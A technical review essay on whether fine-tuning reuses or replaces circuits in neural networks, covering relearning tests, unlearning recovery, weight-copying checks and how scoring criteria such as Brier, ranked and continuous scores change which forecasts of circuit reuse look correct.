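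The control could already count "b", which largely rules out features useful for counting any letter as the whole explanation for fast relearning. But the control may never have been trained on a prompt that asked it to count "a", so part of the saving could come from an existing ability to interpret such prompts. A closer control would have been trained on "a" in another task, such as finding its position, but never on counting it. The control also doesn't show that the whole circuit survived, because a few surviving parts could speed up relearning. This is a particular concern when the saving is only a third.

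Recovery also had limits. After the compiled model was fine-tuned at a learning rate of 0.01, further training at only 0.0001 restored its old attention pattern. After fine-tuning at 0.1, the pattern did not return. The model that had learned to count from the artificial grammar recovered its old ability even after fine-tuning at the largest rate in that experiment. This does not show that learned circuits are more durable, because "large" and "small" refer to different rates in the two experiments.

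### Stories without twists

To test more realistic text, Jain and colleagues trained models with 91 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They then tried to remove the ability to write plot twists in three ways:

- Filtering removed all stories with twists from the fine-tuning data.
- Filtering with randomisation also added the instruction "Twist" to stories that had none.
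- Filtering with relabelling changed the instruction "Foreshadowing" to "Twist".

Finally, they trained each model on stories with twists. The control's pretraining data had included no such stories. The table shows the percentage of generated stories that a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 classified as having a twist.

| Removal method | Learning rate | Before | After 30 steps | After 300 | After 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
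| Filtering | Medium | 44 | 81 | 81 | 82 |
| With randomisation | Medium | 12 | 56 | 69 | 75 |
| With relabelling | Medium | 31 | 88 | 50 | 75 |
| Filtering | Small | 69 | 88 | 75 | 94 |
| With randomisation | Small | 12 | 44 | 81 | 81 |
| With relabelling | Small | 50 | 81 | 62 | 81 |
| Control | n/a | 12 | 31 | 44 | 81 |

Four of the six models still wrote far more twists than the control before any retraining, so their quick recovery is unsurprising. The two randomisation models give the fairest comparison because they started at 12%, the same as the control. They reached 56% and 44% after 30 steps, compared with 31% for the control, and were well ahead after 300. The percentages are noisy, as the drop from 88 to 50 in one row suggests, but the fine-tuned models also reached a lower loss on stories with twists than the control ever did.

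Probes for twists stayed nearly as accurate after fine-tuning as before, especially at the small learning rate. But they test whether the model can recognise a twist, which is easier than writing one. The retraining results are more relevant to whether the old writing ability survived.

### How long does an unused ability last?

A circuit may survive 10,000 steps of fine-tuning but be lost by a million. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained transformers on an artificial language with four levels of structure. In their main experiment, each symbol could be expanded in six ways, and fine-tuning then used only three of them. The models soon stopped producing the other three, but for orders of magnitude more steps they could still interpret those forms in a prompt.

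The two changes also depended differently on the learning rate η:

Steps until the behaviour disappears ∝ 1/η

Steps until the representation decays ∝ 1/η²

Luo and colleagues attribute the difference to the cause of each change. Training the model to stop producing the deleted forms moves the weights in a consistent direction, so its effect grows in proportion to the number of steps. The slow decay comes from random variation between training batches, and random movements add up only with the square root of the number of steps. Tripling the learning rate should therefore suppress the behaviour three times sooner but destroy the representation nine times sooner. A penalty that pulled the weights towards their pretrained values could prevent the decay without bringing the behaviour back.

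They also took checkpoints of one model from throughout fine-tuning and retrained each on the full language. At the three upper levels, the model relearned the deleted forms faster than a new network learned them, as long as retraining began before the representations decayed. But relearning began to slow while a linear probe could still read the old representations almost perfectly. At the bottom level, relearning always took longer than learning from scratch, because a new network learns that level in very few steps, while the fine-tuned one must first undo the suppression. Slow recovery is therefore weak evidence that a representation is gone.

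The pattern was similar in a model pretrained on English and French and then fine-tuned on English alone. Within 100 steps, it no longer wrote French well. For a while it could recover French immediately, but its ability to relearn fell sharply once its representations of French began to decay.

### What else changes the speed of recovery?

The choice of retraining data can affect recovery time as much as what the model has kept. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) studied language models after unlearning (training meant to remove particular knowledge). The models recovered the knowledge more readily from text with a similar sentence structure than from text on the same topic. LoRA also restored it faster than retraining all the weights. Two researchers could therefore measure different recovery times for the same model if they retrained it differently.

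A model can also recover one ability while losing others. In *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026), models were retrained on five examples of the data they had been trained to forget. After the unlearning method SCRUB, the model recovered within four or five epochs (passes through the training data), but its accuracy on the data it was supposed to retain was 0%. A recovery test should therefore require the model to keep its other abilities.

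With a good control, the measured reduction in retraining steps can be small. *Lost but not erased* (2026) trained a speech model on one language, switched it to another, and later retrained it on the first. It reached 70% accuracy in 12.8% fewer steps than a model that had started with a third language. Both models had been trained on an earlier language and then switched, so the advantage probably reflects something specific to the lost language. It disappeared when the earliest layers came from a different model, which is some evidence that the remaining knowledge was in those layers.

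### Two working circuits, two speeds

Some researchers measure how quickly a model learns a related new task instead of how quickly it recovers the old one. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of why this adaptation time cannot show whether a circuit is present.

Sager and colleagues trained small networks on addition modulo 31, which works like addition on a clock with 31 hours. Ordinary training produced a concentrated circuit that used the equivalent of about 154 of the 256 neurons in the first hidden layer. Adjusting the training signal so that every neuron received the same amount of it produced a distributed circuit that used about 254. Both networks ran the same algorithm, with test accuracies of 99.8% for the concentrated circuit and 97.6% for the distributed one. They then trained each network on a new operation and counted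 the epochs until it reached 90% accuracy.

| New task | From concentrated circuit | From distributed circuit | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtraction | 640 | 1,540 | 1,410 |
| Multiplication | 1,800 | 1,940 | 1,200 |

Compared with training from scratch, the saving on subtraction was 0.55 for the concentrated circuit and −0.09 for the distributed one. The network with the distributed circuit could add almost perfectly, so its failure to learn subtraction faster than a new network does not show that it lacked an addition circuit. Both networks learned multiplication, which does not share the features that addition uses, more slowly than a new network did.

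Much of the concentrated network's advantage came from neurons outside its circuit. Removing the nearly unused neurons left its accuracy at addition unchanged but raised the time it took to adapt to subtraction from 652 to 1,204 epochs in a separate set of runs. The distributed network took 1,480, so the nearly unused neurons accounted for about two-thirds of the difference. In this case, fast adaptation was partly a sign that training had brought new components into use.

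Adaptation time also depends on the new task. When the task needed only a different final step, such as adding 7 to the sum, both networks learned it several times faster than a new network did, and neither had a consistent advantage. Adaptation time therefore measures how useful the circuit and the spare capacity around it are for a particular task. The speed of relearning the old task is a more relevant test of whether the circuit is still present, but it also depends on everything else in the model.

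### Testing presence without retraining

When the circuit is known, one could test this more directly by copying the old head's weights from the fine-tuned letter counter into the base model, leaving the base model's MLP block in place, and checking whether the combined model still counts "a". If fine-tuning added a new head, the test would succeed, so the old head is still present even though the fine-tuned model doesn't use it. If it re-aimed the old head, the combined model would count "b". If it moved the count, the test would fail because the old head has decayed, even though the fine-tuned model counts "a" perfectly.

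This test cannot rebuild the head while measuring it, whereas reverse fine-tuning can. But it can fail, like other tests that copy weights, if the head changed together with the components around it.

A forecast about an unused circuit therefore needs separate probabilities for use and presence. For the letter counter, a forecaster might give a probability of 0.3 that ablating the old head will halve accuracy on the new task, and 0.9 that the head will still count "a" when copied into the base model. If presence is instead tested by whether training recovers the circuit, the forecast must also specify the data, learning rate, number of steps, control, and how much training must be saved relative to the control.

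## How does the choice of criterion change which forecasts are correct?

Tests of reuse often disagree about the same model, so a forecast can be right under one test and wrong under another. A constructed example with the five fine-tuned letter counters and three invented forecasters shows how large this effect can be. Its numbers illustrate the scoring and are not evidence about real models.

### Three forecasters, four criteria

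Before each of five fine-tuning runs, forecasters X, Y and Z each state a probability that the old circuit will be reused. After training, four criteria give verdicts, with 1 for reuse and 0 for anything else:

- Dependence: ablating the old head measurably changes the model's output.
- Computation: the answer still comes from a count of "a", whichever components produce it.
- Overlap: the old and new circuits have a Jaccard overlap of at least 0.5, counted in components.
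- Rank: the weight change has low rank. All five runs used LoRA, so it always does.

| Outcome | X | Y | Z | Dependence | Computation | Overlap | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-aimed head | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Added constant | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| New head | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Recruited heads | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Moved count | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

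The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the forecasts and the verdicts, so lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 0.5 scores 0.25. Under dependence, for example, X scores

(0.1² + 0.1² + 0.2² + 0.2² + 0.2²) / 5 = 0.028

| Criterion | X | Y | Z | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence | 0.028 | 0.274 | 0.330 | X |
| Computation | 0.308 | 0.034 | 0.330 | Y |
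| Overlap | 0.148 | 0.394 | 0.490 | X |
| Rank | 0.268 | 0.274 | 0.010 | Z |

X and Y differ on only two runs. In the re-aimed head run, the model still needs the old head, but that head now counts "b". In the moved count run, the model still counts "a" but uses another head to do it. The dependence and computation criteria give opposite results on both runs, so switching criteria reverses the ranking of X and Y.

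Overlap agrees with dependence on those two runs, so X wins again. X's score is worse than before, though, because the recruited heads make the new circuit much larger than the old one. This lowers the overlap to 0.18, so X and Y are both penalized heavily for forecasting 0.8.

Z gets the best score under the rank criterion without knowing anything about circuits. LoRA guarantees a low rank, so anyone who knows the training method knows the verdict before training starts. Z would have scored even better by forecasting 1 every time.

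Suppose we score each forecast only by whether it was on the right side of 0.5. X then gets five out of five under dependence and three under computation, while Y gets three and five. But X and Y may have expected the same changes. Someone who foresaw the re-aimed head would say 0.9 if "reuse" meant the same components and 0.2 if it meant the same computation. In that case, the scores measure only which definition each forecaster had in mind.

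### Moving the threshold

The order can also change within one criterion. The next table changes only how the overlap rule works. Its verdicts are listed in the same order as the five outcomes above.

| Rule | Verdicts | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard of components at least 0.7 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.308 | 0.554 | 0.650 |
| Jaccard of components at least 0.5 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.148 | 0.394 | 0.490 |
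| Jaccard of components at least 0.3 | 1, 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0.388 | 0.394 | 0.170 |
| Containment of components at least 0.5 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.268 | 0.274 | 0.010 |
| Containment of edges at least 0.5 | 1, 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.028 | 0.274 | 0.330 |

Lowering the Jaccard threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 makes Z the winner, because the shared MLP block is then enough for the new-head and moved-count runs to pass. Component containment is exactly 0.5 in both runs, so requiring "more than 0.5" instead of "at least 0.5" would flip both verdicts and make X the winner.

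Dependence also has a threshold. If the rule required that ablating the old head halve accuracy, the recruited heads would fail it, because the old head is only one of ten that carry the count. X's score would then rise from 0.028 to 0.148.

Published measures can also cross a threshold when the criterion changes. Li and Subramani measured how much of a single example's circuit recurs across a task. The mean for heads and MLP blocks was 60.8% when a component had to appear in 85% of examples, and 38.5% when it had to appear in all of them. The first figure would meet a 50% threshold for reuse and the second would not. They measured reuse across examples rather than across fine-tuning, but a fine-tuning study that builds its circuits this way would also have to choose how many examples a component must appear in.

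### Re-scoring the entity-tracking models

Prakash and colleagues did not set a threshold for calling a circuit reused, so we can apply several to their published figures.

| Rule | Vicuna-7B | Goat-7B | FLoat-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness at least 0.85 | Reused | Reused | Reused |
| Faithfulness at least 0.90 | Reused | Not reused | Not reused |
| Share of improvement at least 0.5 | Gain too small | Not reused | Not reused |
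| Jaccard overlap at least 0.5 | No new circuit to compare | Not reused | Not reused |
| Containment at least 0.5 | No new circuit to compare | Reused | Reused |
| Low exact rank | No figure | Reused | Not reused |

Raising the faithfulness threshold by 0.05 flips two of the three verdicts. A forecaster who had said 0.8 for every model would score 0.04 with the lower threshold and 0.44 with the higher one. One who had said 0.3 for every model would go from 0.49 to 0.22 and overtake the first.

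The Jaccard verdicts are the least fair to a forecaster, because the circuits differ too much in size for the score to reach 0.5. The share of improvement is a more reasonable objection to plain reuse, and "reused, with additions" describes these models better than either "reused" or "replaced".

The last row is inferred from the training methods because Prakash and colleagues do not report ranks. An exact-rank rule is a poor rule for scoring because it would separate Goat-7B, which used LoRA, from FLoat-7B, which did not, even though the two have similar faithfulness.

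### A known circuit doesn't settle the ranking

Scoring by faithfulness also requires choosing a type of ablation. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how much this choice matters, using ten InterpBench networks with known circuits and four tasks in pretrained language models with published circuits. For each reference circuit, they made rival circuits of the same size by replacing anywhere from one component to 75% of the components.

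They then compared pairs of circuits on two measures. The first was how often a circuit gave the same answer as the intact model on new prompts, with everything outside the circuit resampled. The second was faithfulness, here meaning how closely the circuit's output probabilities matched the intact model's, under each of three types of ablation. They call a pair misranked if the more faithful circuit gives the same answer as the intact model less often than the other circuit does. The table gives the percentage misranked among pairs that include the reference circuit.

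| Task | Resample ablation | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name completion, GPT-2 small | 4.4 | 33.9 | 3.9 |
| Choosing a later year | 1.7 | 1.7 | 55.6 |
| InterpBench 93 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 71.7 |
| InterpBench 111 | 5.0 | 15.6 | 77.2 |
| InterpBench 97 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

When zero ablation ranked the wrong circuit higher on InterpBench 93, that circuit agreed with the intact model an average of 61 percentage points less often than the one ranked lower. Mean ablation made no such mistakes there, but it did much worse than zero ablation on name completion. No type of ablation was best on every task.

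Resample ablation looks good partly because the agreement test also uses it. The rates also depend on which rivals the researchers created. However, the artificial inputs seem to have been at least partly responsible for the persistent misrankings. Geng and colleagues took 100 of these misrankings and restored some of the signals that the circuit would receive in the intact model, which corrected 96 of them.

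The type of ablation could decide whether the old circuit or a new one better explains a fine-tuned model. Geng and colleagues did not study fine-tuning, but they made the same kind of comparison.

### More than two verdicts

A yes-or-no verdict treats Goat-7B, which kept most of its old circuit and added to it, the same way as a model that kept either everything or nothing. Three ordered verdicts (reused, modified and replaced) lose less information. The ranked probability score extends the Brier score to ordered verdicts:

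RPS = ½ × [(P₁ − O₁)² + (P₂ − O₂)²]

P₁ is the forecast probability that the outcome is "reused", and P₂ is the forecast probability that it is "reused" or "modified". O₁ and O₂ are 1 if the corresponding outcome occurs and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the verdict is "replaced". One forecaster gave probabilities of 0.2 for reused, 0.7 for modified and 0.1 for replaced. Another gave 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The Brier score, summed over the three verdicts, is 1.34 for both. The ranked score is 0.425 for the first and 0.65 for the second, because it penalizes probability placed on "reused" more than probability placed on "modified", which is closer to "replaced".

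Ranking verdicts by how close they are to full reuse makes sense only if they come from a single scale. For example, a circuit could count as "reused" if ablating the old head cuts accuracy by at least half, "modified" if it cuts accuracy by 10% to half, and "replaced" if it cuts accuracy by less. Verdicts based on different criteria have no such order, so neither the re-aimed head nor the moved count is closer to full reuse.

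Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, use two continuous scales instead. Circuit distance adds up how much each edge's effect on the output changes during fine-tuning:

Circuit distance = Σ over edges of |effect before − effect after|

They normalise this sum so that they can compare tasks. Circuit stability is the rank correlation between the edge effects found with two random samples of data in the same model. Together the scales give four states:

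| | High stability | Low stability |
|---|---|---|
| Large distance | A settled mechanism moves to other components | The mechanism moves and is still changing |
| Small distance | The circuit stays as it was | The same components are still being refined |

The table is useful for describing a circuit, but the low-stability column needs care, because noise in the search can also look like movement.

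Forecasting the measurement itself avoids the threshold problem altogether. *TuneAhead* (2026) does this for performance. It predicts a model's score after fine-tuning, and a user can then choose a threshold for deciding whether the training is worth running. For a circuit, the forecaster could give a probability distribution for the drop in accuracy when someone ablates the old head. The continuous ranked probability score would then apply:

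CRPS = ∫ (F(t) − H(t))² dt

The continuous ranked probability score adds up the Brier score, (F(t) − H(t))², over every possible threshold t, so nobody can change the result by picking a convenient one. Here F(t) is the forecast probability that the drop is at most t, and H(t) is 1 if the actual drop is at most t and 0 otherwise. The forecaster must supply a whole distribution, which is harder than giving one number.

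### What would a constant forecast score?

Z's victory under the rank criterion is an extreme case of a common problem. If nearly every run ends in reuse, someone who always says 0.9 will have an excellent Brier score. A skill score corrects for this by comparing the forecaster with a constant forecast at the base rate, meaning the share of runs that end in reuse:

Skill = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score) / (constant forecast's Brier score)

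In the constructed example, the base rate is 0.6 under both dependence and computation, and always forecasting 0.6 scores 0.24. X's skill is 0.88 under dependence and −0.28 under computation. Y's skill is −0.14 under dependence and 0.86 under computation, so each does worse than the constant forecast under the other's definition. Under the rank criterion, every outcome is the same, so the constant forecast scores 0 and skill is undefined.

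The base rate should come from earlier runs, because taking it from the runs being scored gives the constant forecast information that X and Y did not have. It also has to use the same criterion as the runs being scored. Jain and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning rarely alters underlying capabilities, whereas Chen and colleagues found that the circuits changed substantially for all five of their main tasks, and in one test even when the base model already had perfect accuracy. The literature could therefore support a base rate near 1 or one much lower.

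The earlier runs should also resemble the new one. Chen and colleagues found that circuits changed less when the model could already do the task well, and that attention changed more than MLP blocks. A forecaster who knows only these two facts could beat a constant forecast without understanding the particular circuit.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) has a good control for this kind of general knowledge. It uses a measurement on the base model to forecast how much fine-tuning will shift the model's preference between two kinds of response on different prompts, and the forecasts had a correlation of about 0.79 with the actual shifts. But the measurement for one fine-tuning task predicted the shifts from another task nearly as well, so most of the success came from knowing which prompts are easy to shift. The equivalent test for circuits would be to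 score each forecast against a different fine-tuning run on the same base model. If the score hardly changes, the forecaster has learned which circuits tend to survive fine-tuning, but not how the intended run will affect them.

### Chance and uncertain labels

Repeating a run with a different random seed may give a different circuit. If the true probability of a verdict of reuse is q and the forecast is p, the expected Brier score is

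(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term is zero only if the forecaster forecasts q, so the Brier score rewards honesty. No forecast can reduce the second term, so if seven of every ten seeds lead to reuse, even the best forecast has an expected score of 0.21. A score of 0.20 may therefore be excellent for one kind of training and poor for another, and you need several seeds per run to tell which.

Luo, Wang and Tang (2026), in *A Risk Decomposition Framework for Pre-Hoc Fine-Tuning Prediction*, make a related distinction for performance. They divide the squared error of the best possible forecast into a part that remains even after observing all of training and a part that shrinks as more of training is observed. They also derive a limit on how fast the second part can shrink. For circuits, this means a forecaster allowed a short trial run has an advantage over one who isn't. The two should be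 scored separately, or at least given the same access.

The verdict itself may be uncertain even for a single finished model. With 500 prompts, Goat-7B's faithfulness of 0.89 has a standard error of about 0.03, if the errors in the two accuracies are independent. Under a threshold of 0.90, there is then roughly a 37% chance that the true value would pass. Recording a plain 0 charges a forecast of 0.8 with an error of 0.64. Weighting the two possible verdicts by their probabilities gives

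0.37 × (1 − 0.8)² + 0.63 × (0 − 0.8)² = 0.42

This is still a bad score, but a near tie no longer counts as a clear failure. More prompts would be better than any correction, but they would not help when two search methods disagree about which components belong to the circuit.

A study could also leave out uncertain cases. This makes every forecaster look more accurate, because those cases tend to be partial changes, which are the hardest to forecast. A study that does this should fix the exclusion rule in advance and report how many runs it dropped.

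### Writing the rule down before training

A usable forecast for the letter counter might read: "After 10,000 steps of LoRA training on random strings, there is a 0.8 probability that replacing the old head's output with its average in the fine-tuned model will cut accuracy on 1,000 new strings by at least half. The run counts only if the model first reaches 95% accuracy on the new task." The last condition prevents a failed training run from counting as reuse.

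The rule also has to specify which checkpoint the tested circuit comes from. Wang and colleagues report faithfulness above 80% on most of their tasks, before fine-tuning and at every checkpoint. But they measured each score on the circuit found at that checkpoint, so the scores could stay high even if training had completely replaced the original circuit.

Other interpretability studies have already done this. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), which studies sign errors in mathematics, fixed its data split, the layers to test, six predictions and a numerical pass mark for each before computing any results on the held-out data. It recorded these choices in git, which tracks versions of files, and reported both passes and misses. Git dates come from the researchers' own computers, so publishing the record before training would be stronger evidence that the choices came first.

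*Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) compares methods for training models to ignore misleading hints, and includes predictions about a model's internals. One prediction, which held for every seed, was that two of the methods would change what attention heads write in earlier layers, on average, than a third method would. Another, which failed, was that the same two methods would make certain early heads attend at least 30% less to the hint used in training, while attention to other hints stayed about the same. The predictions don't include probabilities, so one can count how many were right but can't tell whether the researchers were overconfident.

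### One criterion or several?

A single primary criterion makes it much harder to choose a favourable result afterwards. In the constructed example, each of the three forecasters wins under at least one of the four criteria, so each could publish a table in which they came first. A single criterion also gives one number to compare across studies, and people must decide what they want to know before they see the answer.

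The argument for using several criteria is that they measure different things. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding and testing circuits, reports behaviour recovery, component overlap and performance under ablation separately because they can disagree. For example, Li and Subramani found that the circuits for different Boolean logic examples shared many heads and MLP blocks, but ablating the shared parts did little more damage than ablating random ones. Overlap alone would have made the shared parts look important.

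A profile scores each criterion separately, so a forecaster who foresees the re-aimed head can assign 0.9 to dependence and 0.1 to computation and be right about both. X and Y would no longer have to guess what "reused" means. However, a profile requires more experiments per run and gives forecasters more chances to score well on one criterion by luck.

Averaging the scores across all four criteria would be a mistake. The averages are 0.188 for X, 0.244 for Y and 0.290 for Z, so Y, who was almost perfect about the computation, scores barely better than someone who always says 0.5. Averaging also gives the rank criterion a quarter of the weight, although that criterion tested nothing.

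For a known circuit, the most practical compromise is probably to make dependence on the old components the primary criterion and to ask for a separate forecast about the computation. Testing dependence doesn't require searching for a new circuit, and checking the computation catches a re-aimed head, which the model still depends on but which now does something different. Overlap and rank can help explain a result, but they should not be used to score the forecasts.

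### Has anyone scored such a forecast?

Nobody appears to have published forecasts of reuse or replacement and scored them against known circuits. The closest work is *Beyond Static Interpretability*, which predicts which components will matter most after fine-tuning.

Such predictions would help methods that train only the components that matter for a task and freeze the rest. On arithmetic, Chen and colleagues found that choosing 800 components from the base model's circuit worked no better than choosing 800 at random. Choosing them from the circuit of an already fine-tuned model worked much better, but once a model has been fine-tuned, there is no need to choose which components to train.

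*Beyond Static Interpretability* tries to estimate that later circuit in advance. It first fine-tunes the model very slightly, on 1% of the data at 1% of the usual learning rate. It then assumes that training will continue in the same direction:

Predicted effect = current effect + ½ × [S(θ) + S(θ + KΔ)] × KΔ

Here θ is the base model's weights, Δ is the small change to them from the trial run, and K is how many times further full training will go than the trial run. S measures how quickly a component's effect on the output changes as the weights change.

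The table compares three forecasts for Mistral-7B. The first number is the share of the 50 most important components that appear in the forecast. The second is the KL divergence between the outputs of the forecast circuit and those of the fully fine-tuned model's circuit, where lower is better.

| Task | Base model's circuit | Circuit after trial run | Extrapolated circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing a repeated pattern | 22% / 1.37 | 18% / 1.29 | 28% / 1.03 |
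| Choosing a pronoun | 18% / 1.57 | 22% / 2.23 | 36% / 1.31 |
| Name completion | 20% / 1.72 | 22% / 1.25 | 32% / 0.93 |
| Completing code documentation | 24% / 1.31 | 22% / 1.04 | 28% / 1.01 |

The extrapolated forecast scores best on both measures in all four tasks. The ranking of the other two forecasts depends on whether we score the components or the outputs in three of the four tasks. This is the same kind of reversal as in the constructed example, although a gap of two percentage points is only one component out of 50.

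The comparison falls short of a test against a known circuit in several ways. The target comes from a search, so it includes any errors that search made. The useful range of K came from comparing predictions with the fully fine-tuned model, so the method partly relied on the result it was meant to predict. An alternative version predicts K with a small network, but that network was also trained on overlaps with fully fine-tuned models. The ten most important components carried almost 90% of the total effect, so a count that treats 50 components equally gives most of its weight to components that hardly matter.

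Other predictions made before fine-tuning are about a model's behaviour or performance. *TuneAhead* and the risk framework of Luo, Wang and Tang both forecast performance. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) uses a model's internal activations before training on a narrow task to predict its behaviour afterwards, specifically how harmless its answers will be.

Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026) come closer to the question of reuse in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*. They derive how the scale of the initial weights affects whether a simple kind of network will reuse the features it learned in pretraining, refine them, or do both. Smaller initial weights in the earlier layers let a network do both. But they test the theory by measuring the network's error on new data. Two networks with different circuits could have the same error, so a correct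 prediction of error does not confirm a prediction about circuits.

The materials for a direct test already exist: one could collect forecasts, then fine-tune the InterpBench networks with ordinary training, using several tasks and seeds. Each network would need checking beforehand, which *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* does by reloading the saved weights and comparing the network's answers with its program's on new inputs. The test would also need far more than five runs. If two forecasters' Brier scores differ by 0.05 on average, and the difference has a standard deviation of 0.3 between runs, about 144 independent runs are needed for the gap to be twice its standard error.
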